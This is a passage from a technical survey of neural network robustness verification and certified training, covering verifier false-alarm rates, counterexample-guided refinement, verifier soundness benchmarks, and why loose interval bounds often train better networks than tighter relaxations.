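$$\frac{R}{A} \;\le\; \text{false-alarm rate} \;\le\; \frac{R+T}{A}$$

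Here is an invented case with 1,000 test images:

| Result | Images | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Network misclassifies the unperturbed image | 20 | 980 |
| Attack finds an error | 60 | 920 |
| Cheap verifier finds a proof | 800 | 120 |
| Complete verifier finds a proof | 85 | 35 |
| Complete verifier finds an error | 15 | 20 |

The fast verifier certifies 800 of the 980 correctly classified images, which leaves 180 alarms. At least 85 of these are false, and if all 20 timeouts are robust, 105 are, so the false-alarm rate is between 47% and 58%. The fast verifier alone would give an error rate of 20%, while the true rate is between 9.5% and 11.5%. Dropping the timeouts would give a single false-alarm rate of 53% (85 out of 160), but this assumes that false alarms are as common among the timeouts as among the other alarms.

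### Testing a single alarm

A linear relaxation also yields a point to check. Its lower bound on the margin has the form $m(x) \ge w \cdot x + b$. This bound is lowest at the input x* where each pixel with a positive weight in $w$ is at its lower limit and each pixel with a negative weight is at its upper limit. If the real network misclassifies x*, then x* is a real error. Otherwise, the violation at x* is spurious and the verifier has to refine the bound.

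Take the network from the previous section with 0.1 added to its margin, $m(x) = \text{ReLU}(x+1) - \text{ReLU}(x+0.5) + 0.1$, at a radius of 1.2 around 0. Fast-Lin gives

$$m(x) \;\ge\; 0.208x + 0.167$$

which is lowest at x = −1.2, where it equals −0.083. The real margin there is 0.1, so the network's answer is correct. The relaxation had put ReLU(x + 1) at −0.18, which is impossible, while its value for the other neuron was exact. The verifier therefore splits the ball at x = −1, where the first neuron switches on, and computes new bounds for each part. Below −1 both neurons are off and the margin is exactly 0.1. Above −1 the new bound is 0.227(x + 1) + 0.1, which is never less than 0.1. Both parts now have a proof, so the alarm was false.

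The correct answer at −1.2 did not by itself prove that the alarm was false. Suppose another network has the margin $m(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) - 0.05$, which equals |x| − 0.05, and the example is at 0.5 with a radius of 0.6. Fast-Lin's bound is lowest at x = −0.1, where the real margin is 0.05, so the network is correct there and the violation is spurious. But the alarm is justified because the margin at x = 0 is −0.05, a real error. When the verifier splits the ball at 0, the bound on each part becomes exact and its lowest point is x = 0, which exposes the error.

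This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It was already well established in other kinds of verification when *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applied it to neural networks. The paper's over-approximation is a smaller network. To prove that an output never exceeds some limit, it merges neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the original gives 3 at some input and the smaller network gives 5, both are within a limit of 10, but if the limit is 4, only the smaller network exceeds it, so the input is a spurious counterexample.

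Merging is safe only for neurons that affect the output in the same direction, so the method first replaces each neuron with up to four copies, sorted by the signs of their outgoing weights and by whether increasing their values increases the output. When it merges two neurons whose increase raises the output, the new neuron takes the larger of their weights on each incoming connection and the sum of their weights on each outgoing connection.

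When a counterexample is spurious, the method separates one neuron from its merged group. For each neuron, it multiplies the change that merging made to an incoming weight by the change that merging made to the neuron's value at the counterexample. It then separates the neuron with the largest product. In one example, three neurons have values of 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has a value of 4. The products are 9, 0 and 4, so the first neuron leaves the group. The loop must end, because after enough separations the network is equivalent to the original and has no spurious counterexamples.

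Elboher and colleagues tested the method on 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and in most cases it was much faster than the underlying verifier alone. Starting by merging as many neurons as possible almost always worked better than a more careful start, though they had expected it to be too crude. In the runs that finished, the method settled the queries on networks that averaged 269 neurons, 13% fewer than the 310 in the originals, even though copying neurons had first made the networks up to four times larger.

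In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) keep the whole network and use the spurious counterexample x* to decide which unstable neuron to split. Suppose one neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. If their inputs at x* are 8 and 0, the upper line is too high by 1 for the first neuron and by 2 for the second. With equal weights, splitting the second removes twice as much error, even though its range is narrower.

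Each neuron's score is this error multiplied by the neuron's weight in the bound. The score counts only errors from upper lines, because the verifier, αβ-CROWN, can already adjust the slopes of the lower lines. This can leave the rule with no useful scores. In the first example above, the error lies entirely in a lower line, so both neurons score 0, even though no choice of slope removes the alarm.

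The table compares the new rule with BaBSR, a standard rule that estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Branches are the subproblems that the search creates. All figures are means.

| Network | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, new rule | Time, BaBSR | Time, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 | 8 | 9.8 s | 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 40.7 s | 29.4 s |
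| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 25.2 s | 30.9 s |
| MNIST | 911 | 996 | 8.5 s | 9.6 s |

On the wide network, the new rule needed no more branches than BaBSR in 83% of cases, but a few hard cases raised its mean branch count. A rule that chooses more slowly, by trying out splits first, needed fewer branches on all four networks and less time on three. Measuring the errors at the counterexample x* does help. When Li and colleagues measured them at the centre of the region instead, verifying the wide network took 79,847 branches.

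### Exact error rates against earlier bounds

Tjeng and colleagues determined whether an adversarial example exists within the allowed radius for each of the 10,000 MNIST test images on five networks, so their results give exact false-alarm rates for the bounds that earlier papers reported. The first four rows below are for a small convolutional network trained with a linear relaxation, separately at each radius. The last row is for a fully connected network trained against PGD.

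| Radius | Error on unperturbed images | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Error according to earlier bound | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 39% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 37% |
| 0.1 (PGD) | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% | 50% |

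The last column is the difference between the bound and the exact error, divided by the percentage of images with alarms. At 0.2, for example, 17.50 − 4.23 = 13.27% of the images had alarms, and 17.50 − 10.68 = 6.82% had false alarms. If the misclassified images also count as alarms, the share of alarms that are false drops to between 22% and 39%.

Between a third and a half of the alarms were therefore false, even though four of the five networks had been trained with the same kind of bound. On those four, false alarms rose from 1.4% of all images at a radius of 0.1 to 13.5% at 0.4. The share of alarms that were false did not keep rising, because real errors increased as well. Each radius has its own network, so the table doesn't show how a larger radius would affect a single network.

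A larger convolutional network had more false alarms, 53% at a radius of 0.1 and 58% at 0.3, with almost no timeouts. That fits the earlier finding that slack grows with depth and width. Some of the difference may have another cause. The exact search considered only pixel values from 0 to 1, so any earlier bound that allowed values outside this range would have also covered points that aren't images.

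The figures also show why an attack and a bound are not enough. At a radius of 0.1, 84% of the images that neither PGD nor the bound could settle turned out to be robust, so those alarms were false. At 0.4 only 58% were robust, and the other 42% had real errors that PGD had missed. Tjeng and colleagues looked into these misses by running PGD from a single random starting point, and found that it failed most often when the nearest error was close to the edge of the ball. They point out that a network could therefore look robust under PGD if its errors all lay near the edge.

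A complete check of the small convolutional network took about 10 hours on eight processor cores, similar to its training time. The verifier saved time by computing interval bounds first and using slower linear programming only for neurons that the intervals left unstable. At a radius of 0.1, it settled more than 95% of the images without splitting any neurons. Verification time depends heavily on how the network was trained. A network of the same shape trained against PGD had 546 unstable neurons per image instead of 121. Verifying it took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5, and 3% of the images timed out.

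### Several verifiers in sequence

Since a sound verifier's proof is valid whatever other verifiers report, an image is robust if any one of them certifies it. Maleki and Adibi build their cascade on this principle. It tries the cheapest verifier first and passes on only the images that still lack a proof. If S₁, S₂, … are the sets of images that each verifier can certify and X is the test set, then

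$$\text{certified accuracy} = \frac{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \cdots|}{|X|}$$

This is at least as high as the best single verifier's score. If the verifiers take T₁, T₂, … per image on average, the total time is $|X|\,T_1 + |X \setminus S_1|\,T_2 + \cdots$, so the slow verifiers add little time when the fast first one certifies many images.

Their cascade runs a linear relaxation first, then a semidefinite one, which also constrains the products of pairs of neuron values. The semidefinite verifier gives much tighter bounds but took an average of 329 minutes per image. They tested two MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1. The networks had the same architecture, but one was trained with a semidefinite method and the other with a linear relaxation.

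| | Trained with semidefinite method | Trained with linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by linear verifier | 42% | 82% |
| Certified by semidefinite verifier | 88% | 88% |
| Certified by cascade | 88% | 88% |
| Broken by PGD | 10% | 12% |
| Minutes per image, cascade | 191 | 59 |

(The text of the paper once gives 88% instead of 82% for the linear verifier, but the time saved fits 82%.)

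The linear verifier alone makes the first network look far less robust than the second, but the semidefinite verifier certifies the same share of images on both. PGD shows that true robust accuracy is at most two percentage points above that share on the first network and equal to it on the second. If every uncertified image counts as an alarm, 79% to 83% of the linear verifier's alarms were false on the first network, compared with 33% on the second. The sample was probably small, since the certified and PGD accuracies are all even percentages, as they would be with 50 images.

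Other experiments support this. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* reports that linear bounds were very loose on MNIST networks with ordinary or attack-based training, and much closer to the exact error on networks trained with a linear relaxation. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that its own bounds, though tighter than simpler ones, were too loose to be meaningful on general networks and became useful only when networks were trained to minimise them. Ranking networks with a single incomplete verifier therefore partly measures which of them were trained to suit that verifier.

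The tighter method doesn't always certify every image that the looser one can. In another of Maleki and Adibi's tests, the linear verifier certified 14% of the images, the semidefinite one 22% and the cascade 36%, so no image had a proof from both. Maleki and Adibi explain that the semidefinite solver often fails to converge, which can also leave a robust image without a proof. PGD showed that at most 48% of the images could be robust, which leaves 12% undecided.

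Complete verifiers with a time limit have the same weakness. On the network with 16.5% timeouts, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues ran out of time on 372 images that an earlier incomplete verifier had certified. Combining the two sets of proofs lowers the upper limit on the error rate from 30.8% to 27.1%. The earlier verifier's false-alarm rate is then between 25% and 67%, and only more computing time or a better verifier could narrow that range.

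### When a verifier certifies a network that fails

All these calculations assume that the complete verifier is sound. If a bug makes it certify an image with a real error, the calculations count that error as a false alarm and make the incomplete verifier look looser than it is.

Such bugs are hard to notice because developers usually check verifiers against each other. If one verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the result is correct. In a 2023 verification competition, a version of the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in one set of benchmarks, and these results later turned out to be unsound.

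In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by training networks with errors in known places. They start with random inputs and random labels from two classes. For half of the inputs, they choose a random point near the edge of the ball and train the network to give the wrong answer there. At the same time, they train it against PGD so that it gives the right answer everywhere else an attack is likely to reach.

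The two goals conflict, and two changes to the training make them compatible. The loss stops rewarding a larger lead for the wrong class at the planted point once that lead reaches 0.01, because a larger lead makes the error easier to find. The network also trains on the attacks from the last 300 epochs, so that it stays resistant to the older ones. Zhou and colleagues then discard any planted error that AutoAttack or PGD can find, even when PGD runs for 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. On the two networks they examined, the remaining errors were on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classifies correctly.

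The finished benchmark has 206 hidden errors in 26 small networks. It also includes inputs without planted errors, so that developers can't simply assume that every case should fail. Any claim of robustness on one of the 206 is false. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, some in several versions, with a limit of 100 seconds per case:

- αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT made false claims on two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small patch of values with its average. On one of these networks, each verifier claimed to have proved all nine cases with hidden errors when it split neurons, and some of them when it split the input region.
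- The 2023 version of Marabou made 29 false claims out of 30 on one network with tanh activations and two vision transformers.
- PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made none, though neither could handle the transformers.

The pooling errors came from a bug in a library that αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT share. The library was written as if neighbouring patches never overlap, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Comparing the two verifiers' answers would not have revealed the bug, because both contained it. The library's developers have since fixed it. The cause of Marabou's false claims is still unknown, but its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an outside solver.

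A verifier can pass this test without being sound. Most of the time, the verifiers neither reported a proof nor found the hidden error, and a verifier that timed out on every case would pass. The inputs without planted errors partly guard against this by showing whether a verifier can prove anything on these networks. The networks are also tiny, with at most 75 input values, and the test would miss a bug in a kind of layer that none of them contains.

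## Choosing a bound to train with

IBP, the loosest bound in common use, trains the best networks on some tasks. On other tasks, a looser bound trains a worse network, as one would expect given that slack adds errors to the training loss that no input produces.

Fast-Lin, DeepZ and COAP all use the same relaxation, and CROWN and DeepPoly share a different one. CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds (IBP), which take little compute, for the hidden layers and CROWN for the last step. Training with CROWN-IBP usually switches to IBP alone as it goes on.

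### Training on bounds and training on attacks

De Bartolomeis and colleagues trained one network architecture per dataset, using both attack-based and bound-based training. For bound-based training they tried DeepZ, CROWN-IBP, IBP and Fast-IBP, a version of IBP with a shorter training schedule. They used AutoAttack to measure every network's robust error, the share of test images it gets wrong under attack. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on a verifier, but it may favor attack-based training, since AutoAttack can miss errors.

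The table compares attack-based training with whichever bound gave the lowest robust error. That was Fast-IBP in the first row and DeepZ in the others.

| Setting | Standard error, attacks | Standard error, best bound | Robust error, attacks | Robust error, best bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 0.75 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | about 17% | about 34% | 37.8% | 42.7% |
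| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | about 15% | about 40% | 29.8% | 44.7% |

DeepZ was too computationally demanding to run on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The gaps there reached 35 points in standard error and 20 points in robust error. So on the photographs, bound-based training made networks worse at classifying ordinary images and easier to attack, but it gave them a guarantee that attack-based training doesn't provide.

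MNIST under the ℓ∞ norm is the exception. Bound-based training does better there, and its lead grows with the radius. At 0.3, Fast-IBP had a robust error of 5.8%, compared with 9.5% for attack-based training. At 0.4, the figures were 10.4% and 32.1%. But at these radii, people give many of the altered digits a new label, so part of that lead may come from images where the network should have changed its answer. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Fast-IBP and CROWN-IBP also had an error about two points lower under attack, but they misclassified more than half of the unperturbed images, compared with 24% for the attack-trained network.

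To find out what widens the gap, De Bartolomeis and colleagues built an artificial task. The points of each class lie on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions, with one sphere inside the other, and the class margin is the distance between the two surfaces. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on 500 points, using either attacks or DeepZ, and varied one thing at a time:

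- With the margin fixed at 20, a larger perturbation radius steadily widened the gaps in both standard and robust error. The same happened on CIFAR-10.
- With the perturbation radius fixed at 4, a smaller margin widened the gaps to as much as 30 points in standard error and 35 in robust error.
- In another test they let the attacker move only along a few random directions, then added more. The more directions there are, the more likely it is that one points towards the other class. At a perturbation radius of 5 and a margin of 20, the gaps reached 25 and 45 points.

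The additional errors in the last result must come from the way bound-based training works, not from label-changing points. The surfaces are 20 apart, so a ball of radius 5 doesn't reach halfway to the other class, and a perfect classifier would make no errors.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues trace false adversaries to unstable neurons, which can switch on or off within a perturbation ball. When the classes are close together or the balls are large, the boundary has to bend more to fit between the balls. A ReLU network bends its boundary where neurons switch, so more neurons become unstable. Relaxations are loosest for these neurons. The over-approximation then extends across the best possible boundary even where no real output does, and training penalises the network for it. The researchers counted unstable neurons throughout training and found that the count rose with a larger radius, a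 smaller margin and more directions of attack.

This evidence is correlational because, as De Bartolomeis and colleagues say, nobody can change the number of unstable neurons in a network while keeping everything else fixed. The explanation also fits DeepZ, the bound they used in these experiments, better than it fits IBP, which loses precision even when every neuron is stable.

### The paradox of certified training

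Jovanović and colleagues trained the same network architectures with several bounds and found that IBP, the loosest, produced the best networks. They call this the paradox of certified training. Slack therefore can't be the only thing that harms training. The table gives the certified accuracy of their convolutional networks, each verified with the bound used to train it.

| Bound used in training | MNIST, 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | SVHN, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
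|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 83.7% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, no switch to IBP | 75.4% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| CROWN | 70.2% | 31.5% | 23.4% | out of memory |
| DeepZ | 69.8% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN-IBP, with the switch | 86.6% | 50.9% | 29.3% | 30.3% |

CROWN and DeepZ certified far more than IBP on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, but when used as training bounds, they finished about 17 points behind it. The only method that performs as well as IBP switches to IBP during training.

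The 17 points probably overstate the difference in robustness. Under PGD, the MNIST network trained with DeepZ kept 87.0% accuracy and the one trained with IBP kept 89.7%, a gap of less than three points. Most of the 17 points therefore come from images that DeepZ's verifier left undecided. The IBP figure is also the best of ten runs, but this matters little here because the average was 86.1%. It matters more on a fully connected MNIST network, where IBP averaged 70.7%, about the same as the 70.5% that CROWN-IBP without the switch reached in its single run.

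Training with a tighter bound can produce a less robust network. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with different bounds at a perturbation radius of 0.3, then checked each version with the same complete verifier. Certified accuracy was 77.23% after training with IBP and 66.69% after training with CROWN, the tighter bound. An attack succeeded on almost all of the remaining images in both cases, so the network trained with CROWN was actually less robust.

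### What a perfect optimiser would do

Jovanović and colleagues prove that tightness can't be the cause. Let CR(θ, ε, r) be the share of examples that relaxation r certifies at radius ε on a network with parameters θ. If $r_1$ is strictly tighter than $r_2$, so that it certifies everything $r_2$ does on any network, then

$$\max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta, \varepsilon, r_1) \;\ge\; \max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta, \varepsilon, r_2)$$

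The proof starts from the parameters that are best for $r_2$. With these parameters, the tighter relaxation, $r_1$, certifies at least as many examples as $r_2$ does. With its own best parameters, $r_1$ certifies at least that many.

hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, and the MNIST results show the gap between what is possible and what training finds. On the network that IBP had trained, hBox also certified 86.8% of images. Parameters worth 86.8% to hBox therefore exist, but training with hBox found parameters worth 83.7%.

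The theorem doesn't cover CROWN or DeepZ, because neither is strictly tighter than IBP. On that network, neither could certify more than 46.7% of the images. The theorem also compares the best possible certified accuracies, whereas training minimises a loss on the training images, and the lowest loss may not give the highest certified accuracy. Still, the hBox result suggests that the optimiser is the cause.

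### Jumps in the loss

Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss to determine which way to change each weight. This works badly if the loss jumps, because the slope on one side of a jump can't be used to predict the loss on the other.

Jovanović and colleagues show how CROWN creates a jump with a single weight w. The input x lies between −1 and 1, and the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, which is never below 1. For w between −1 and 1 the neuron is unstable, with an input between w − 1 and w + 1. CROWN picks the lower line for such a neuron by comparing the two ends of this range:

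- If w is 0 or less, it uses the flat line at 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1, which is exact.
- If w is above 0, it uses the sloping line x + w, and the lower bound is (w − 1) + 1 = w.

As w rises past 0, the bound drops from 1 to almost 0, although the network has hardly changed. Suppose we are training to raise the bound and w is 0.1. The slope there is 1, so a small gradient step would increase w and improve the bound slightly. Decreasing w by 0.1 would raise the bound from 0.1 to 1.

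hBox jumps for a different reason. Take the output ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), which is always 0. While the two neurons are unstable, hBox gives each a range from 0 to 1 + w and lets them vary independently, so the lower bound is −1 − w. As w approaches 1, this falls towards −2. At w = 1 the neurons become stable, hBox keeps their exact expressions, the two cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. Gradient descent would move w down, away from the exact bound. IBP gives −2 from w = 1 onwards, which is much worse, but it gets there without a jump.

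Jovanović and colleagues prove that the bounds of IBP and DeepZ change continuously with the network's weights. DeepZ's bounds do so because the two lines it uses to bound a ReLU both have slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the ends of the neuron's input range. When l rises to 0, the slope becomes 1, and when u falls to 0, the slope becomes 0, so the lines match the exact output of a neuron that is always on or always off, respectively.

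### Sensitivity to the weights

DeepZ's loss is continuous, so something else must make it hard to optimise. Jovanović and colleagues propose sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. They shift the first layer's weights by δ in the direction of the gradient and write the final bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. Sensitivity is the highest degree that either polynomial can have.

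For a single unstable neuron whose input limits l and u both change linearly with δ, IBP's lower limit is 0 and its upper limit is u, so the degree stays at 1. DeepZ's lower limit is

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\, l$$

which has a quadratic on top. The next layer adds many such fractions with different denominators, and bringing them together multiplies the degree. With M neurons per layer and B further pairs of ReLU and affine layers after the first, the degree can reach $2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1}$. For two hidden layers of 10 neurons (B = 1), that is 600. For IBP it is 1 at any depth, so its bound consists of straight pieces. CROWN has the same sensitivity as DeepZ and jumps as well. hBox has a sensitivity of 1, so its jumps are its only handicap.

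A function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent can get stuck, but it doesn't necessarily have them. The formula gives an upper limit, and the coefficients of the polynomials matter too, as the paper acknowledges. Jovanović and colleagues plot two small networks on which gradient descent with CROWN and DeepZ ends up with a worse bound than IBP, but they chose the two that best illustrated the problem from a random sample.

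A more controlled experiment separates the effect of tightness from that of jumps by deliberately loosening IBP, widening each neuron's interval before every ReLU. One version adds a fixed width ω at both ends. The other adds a width that varies between 0 and ω and jumps as the interval moves, so its bound is always tighter than the first version's but is discontinuous. The table gives average certified accuracy on MNIST at perturbation radius 0.3 over four runs.

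| Added width ω | Continuous | Tighter, few jumps | Tighter, very many jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 11.3% |

The "continuous" column is a direct test of whether looser bounds train worse networks, because only the looseness changes from row to row, and there they do. The other columns show that a tighter bound helps if it introduces few jumps, while very many jumps can stop training altogether. (A score of 11.3% is what a network gets if it gives every image the same answer.)

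Jovanović and colleagues also looked for a relaxation without the drawbacks. For example, fixing CROWN's lower line at a slope of 1 removes the choice that caused the jump at w = 0, but creates a new jump where a neuron switches off. Also changing how switched-off neurons are treated makes the bound continuous but very loose. None of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are the problem, removing them should let tighter bounds win. Balauca and colleagues test this with Gaussian loss smoothing, which replaces the loss at a set of weights θ by its average over random nearby weights:

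$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta,\, \sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta')\big]$$

The averaged loss provably has no jumps and has less pronounced local optima. The spread σ has to suit the problem. On one small network trained against PGD, a σ of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in CROWN's loss, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared too.

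Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues use two approximations. Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE) draws a random change to all the weights, computes the loss with the change added and with it subtracted, and moves towards the side with the lower loss. Each update uses 128 such pairs and requires no derivatives. Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) averages the ordinary gradients at just two randomly shifted sets of weights.

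Only PGPE's gradient accounts for a jump in the bound. In the CROWN example, with σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound has a slope of about −3.5 at w = 0, so training lowers w and reaches the exact bound. Without smoothing, the slope is 0 to the left of the jump and 1 to the right. RGS averages these to about 0.5, which still has the wrong sign. Balauca and colleagues note this limitation but use RGS because it is up to 40 times faster.

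The first PGPE experiment used a network with 5,000 to 7,000 parameters and started from weights trained against attacks. The table gives certified accuracy measured with a complete verifier.

| Setting | IBP, ordinary training | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary training | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
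| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

Under PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row, as the explanation predicts, but this reversal is partly because IBP got three to four points worse. IBP's loss was already continuous, so PGPE gave it little benefit and introduced problems such as noisy gradient estimates. The clearest support for the explanation is MNIST at radius 0.3, where CROWN gained almost eight points. At the larger radii, however, ordinary training with IBP still gave the best result.

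RGS made it possible to train a network with 166,000 parameters on MNIST and one with 281,000 on CIFAR-10. MTL-IBP, in the last column, is a newer method that combines the IBP loss with a loss on attacked inputs.

| Setting | IBP | CROWN | CROWN, RGS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 95.95% | 97.15% | 96.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.16% | 54.91% | 53.81% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.71% | – | 87.04% | 88.68% |
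| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.12% | – | 25.25% | 29.62% |

At the small radii, CROWN with smoothing was the best of the four. But on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN without smoothing was already almost eight points ahead of IBP, and smoothing added less than two. The larger, deeper network had therefore been enough to remove the paradox at that radius. Balauca and colleagues had expected tightness to matter more in deeper networks, where slack compounds.

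At the large radii, smoothing alone did not make CROWN train well. Starting from IBP-trained weights and continuing with smoothed CROWN did help, reaching 88.69% on MNIST and 29.25% on CIFAR-10, which are gains of about one point and a tenth of a point, respectively, over the IBP networks.

At the rates Balauca and colleagues report, training the larger CIFAR-10 network with smoothed CROWN takes about 350 GPU-hours, compared with one for IBP and just over three for MTL-IBP. RGS only doubles the computation, and the rest of the increase comes from computing CROWN's bounds. PGPE would take about 48 GPU-hours for a single pass through the CIFAR-10 training set. Even with RGS, CROWN took too much compute for the networks of 13 to 17 million parameters on which the leading methods report their results.

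### When a tighter bound helps

These results fit together once the radius and the norm come in. De Bartolomeis and colleagues' robust errors on CIFAR-10 show the ranking change.

| Norm and radius | Attacks | DeepZ | CROWN-IBP | IBP | Fast-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 37.8% | 42.7% | 49.8% | 52.6% | 47.6% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 50.6% | 60.9% | 64.0% | 61.4% | 58.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 69.8% | 77.5% | 67.3% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
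| ℓ2, 36/255 | 29.8% | 44.7% | 78.0% | 68.0% | 84.9% |

DeepZ is the best bound at 2/255 and the worst at 8/255. Jovanović and colleagues' results on MNIST are consistent with this. At a radius of 0.1, on the fully connected network, DeepZ certified 92.5% and IBP 89.5%, and on the convolutional network the two were almost level. They acknowledge that the paradox rarely appears at small radii. They concentrated on large radii because these are the established benchmarks and show the differences most clearly.

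At a small radius, few neurons are unstable, so DeepZ and CROWN are almost exact and their losses jump or bend in few places. IBP still restricts the network at such a radius, for no benefit. As the radius grows, each neuron that becomes unstable makes the linear relaxations looser and harder to optimise.

Mao and colleagues found that training with IBP removes most of the bound's slack. On the MNIST network trained with IBP at radius 0.3, IBP certified all but 2.9 points of the accuracy that survived PGD. On the network trained with DeepZ, DeepZ left 17.2 points undecided. A bound's tightness on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to its slack after training with that bound.

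Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require the strong regularisation that IBP imposes, because a network with many unstable neurons is too hard to certify. That can't be the whole explanation for CROWN's low score at 8/255. The complete verifier certified 25.25% of the images, and only 25.93% survived an attack, so at most 0.68% of the images were robust but uncertified. Training had failed to make the network robust. Balauca and colleagues also say that jumps, roughness and sensitivity may not be the only causes of the paradox.

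In the ℓ2 norm, the tighter bound performs much better even at small radii. This is likely because the ℓ2 norm limits the total size of the perturbation across all pixels, so an attacker who changes one pixel more has less room to change the others. IBP's separate intervals can't represent such a trade-off between neurons.

### What has changed since these comparisons

The scores above date from 2021 to 2024, and most of them come from small networks. The methods that replaced plain IBP kept its bounds but applied them less strictly. SABR bounds only a small box around an attacked input, and MTL-IBP mixes in the attack loss. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using MTL-IBP instead of well-tuned IBP on a 17-million-parameter network raised certified accuracy from 55.99% to 63.24% and standard accuracy from 67.49% to 78.82%. At 8/255, Balauca and colleagues found that MTL-IBP improved on tuned IBP by only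 0.13%.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes IBP as the core of every recent leading method, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* attributes this to IBP's smooth, continuous loss. Attack-based training still offers a better balance of standard accuracy and accuracy under attack.

Some of the reported differences between methods come from tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that most papers report a single configuration, although every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. They automatically searched all of each method's training settings at once and kept every configuration that no other beat on both measures. Most methods improved on their published results. Compared in this way, recent progress was much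 smaller than the papers had claimed, especially at larger radii. SABR was generally best where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high. The older comparisons of bounds also rest on one configuration per method, so a difference of a point or two in them means little.

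## Keeping bound-based training from collapsing

At large radii, IBP is easier to optimise than tighter bounds, but training still fails if it starts at the full radius. When Gowal and colleagues tried this on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, none of their networks learned anything. The best accuracy was 11.35%, the score of a network that answers "1" for every image.

### Bounds on an untrained network

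The trouble starts with the random initial weights. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, measure it with the difference gain, the factor by which one layer increases the average width of the intervals. If each neuron has n inputs, IBP's rule for affine layers gives a factor of $n\,\mathbb{E}|W|$. The ReLU before the layer halves the average width, because the initial weights are as likely to be positive as negative. An interval from −1 to 3 is then as likely as its mirror image from −3 to 1, and the ReLU passes on widths of 3 and 1, an average of 2 from an original 4. So

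$$\text{difference gain} = \frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|$$

A gain of 1 keeps the widths stable. The usual initialisation methods give much larger gains, because they are designed to stabilise the ordinary signal, in which terms of opposite sign cancel. The table shows the gains for layers of a seven-layer convolutional network.

| Initialisation | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
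| Xavier (uniform) | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Kaiming (uniform) | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |
| Shi and colleagues' method | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Multiplying the Xavier gains of the network's six hidden layers gives a factor of about 150,000. At a radius of 8/255, the input intervals are 0.06 wide, so those in the last hidden layer would be more than 9,000 wide.

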